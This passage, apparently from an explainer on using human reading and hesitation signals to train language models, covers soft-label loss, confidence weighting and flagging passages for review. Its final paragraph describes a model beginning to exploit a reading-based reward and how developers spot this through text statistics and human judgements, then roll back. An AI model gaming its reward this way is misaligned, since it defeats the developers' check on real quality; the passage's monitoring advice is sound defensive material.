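where P is the probability that the model in training gives to the choice. This loss is smallest when P equals q, which corresponds to a difference of log(q / (1 − q)) between the two answers' scores. A choice with q = 0.9 therefore asks for a difference of 2.2, and one with q = 0.6 for only 0.4. As long as q stays above 0.5, the behaviour can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it.

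The most promising signs of low confidence are the two from side-by-side comparisons, long reading times per word and frequent switching between the options. A developer can test these signs by asking the same people to judge some pairs again a week later. If they change their minds no more often on pairs they had hesitated over than on other pairs, hesitation should not affect the weights. Weighting by confidence also means the model will learn less from comparisons between answers of similar quality, because people hesitate most over those.

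A **flag for human review** needs the least evidence. In the earlier illustration of long looks, a reviewer who checks 100 flagged passages would find 42 poor ones, compared with 30 among 100 passages chosen at random. This gain may be worthwhile if the reading data cost nothing extra, but not if they require an eye tracker. Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged passages. Otherwise they will miss faults that readers don't notice, such as a fluent but false statement.

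With any of the first three uses, the developer should save copies of the model regularly during training and have people judge new answers from each copy without seeing the reward. It also helps to track the word count, the average word length and the share of repeated phrases, because they change early when a model starts to exploit a reading measure. If the reward keeps rising while the human judgements level off or fall, the developer should stop training and return to the last copy that people rated as an improvement.
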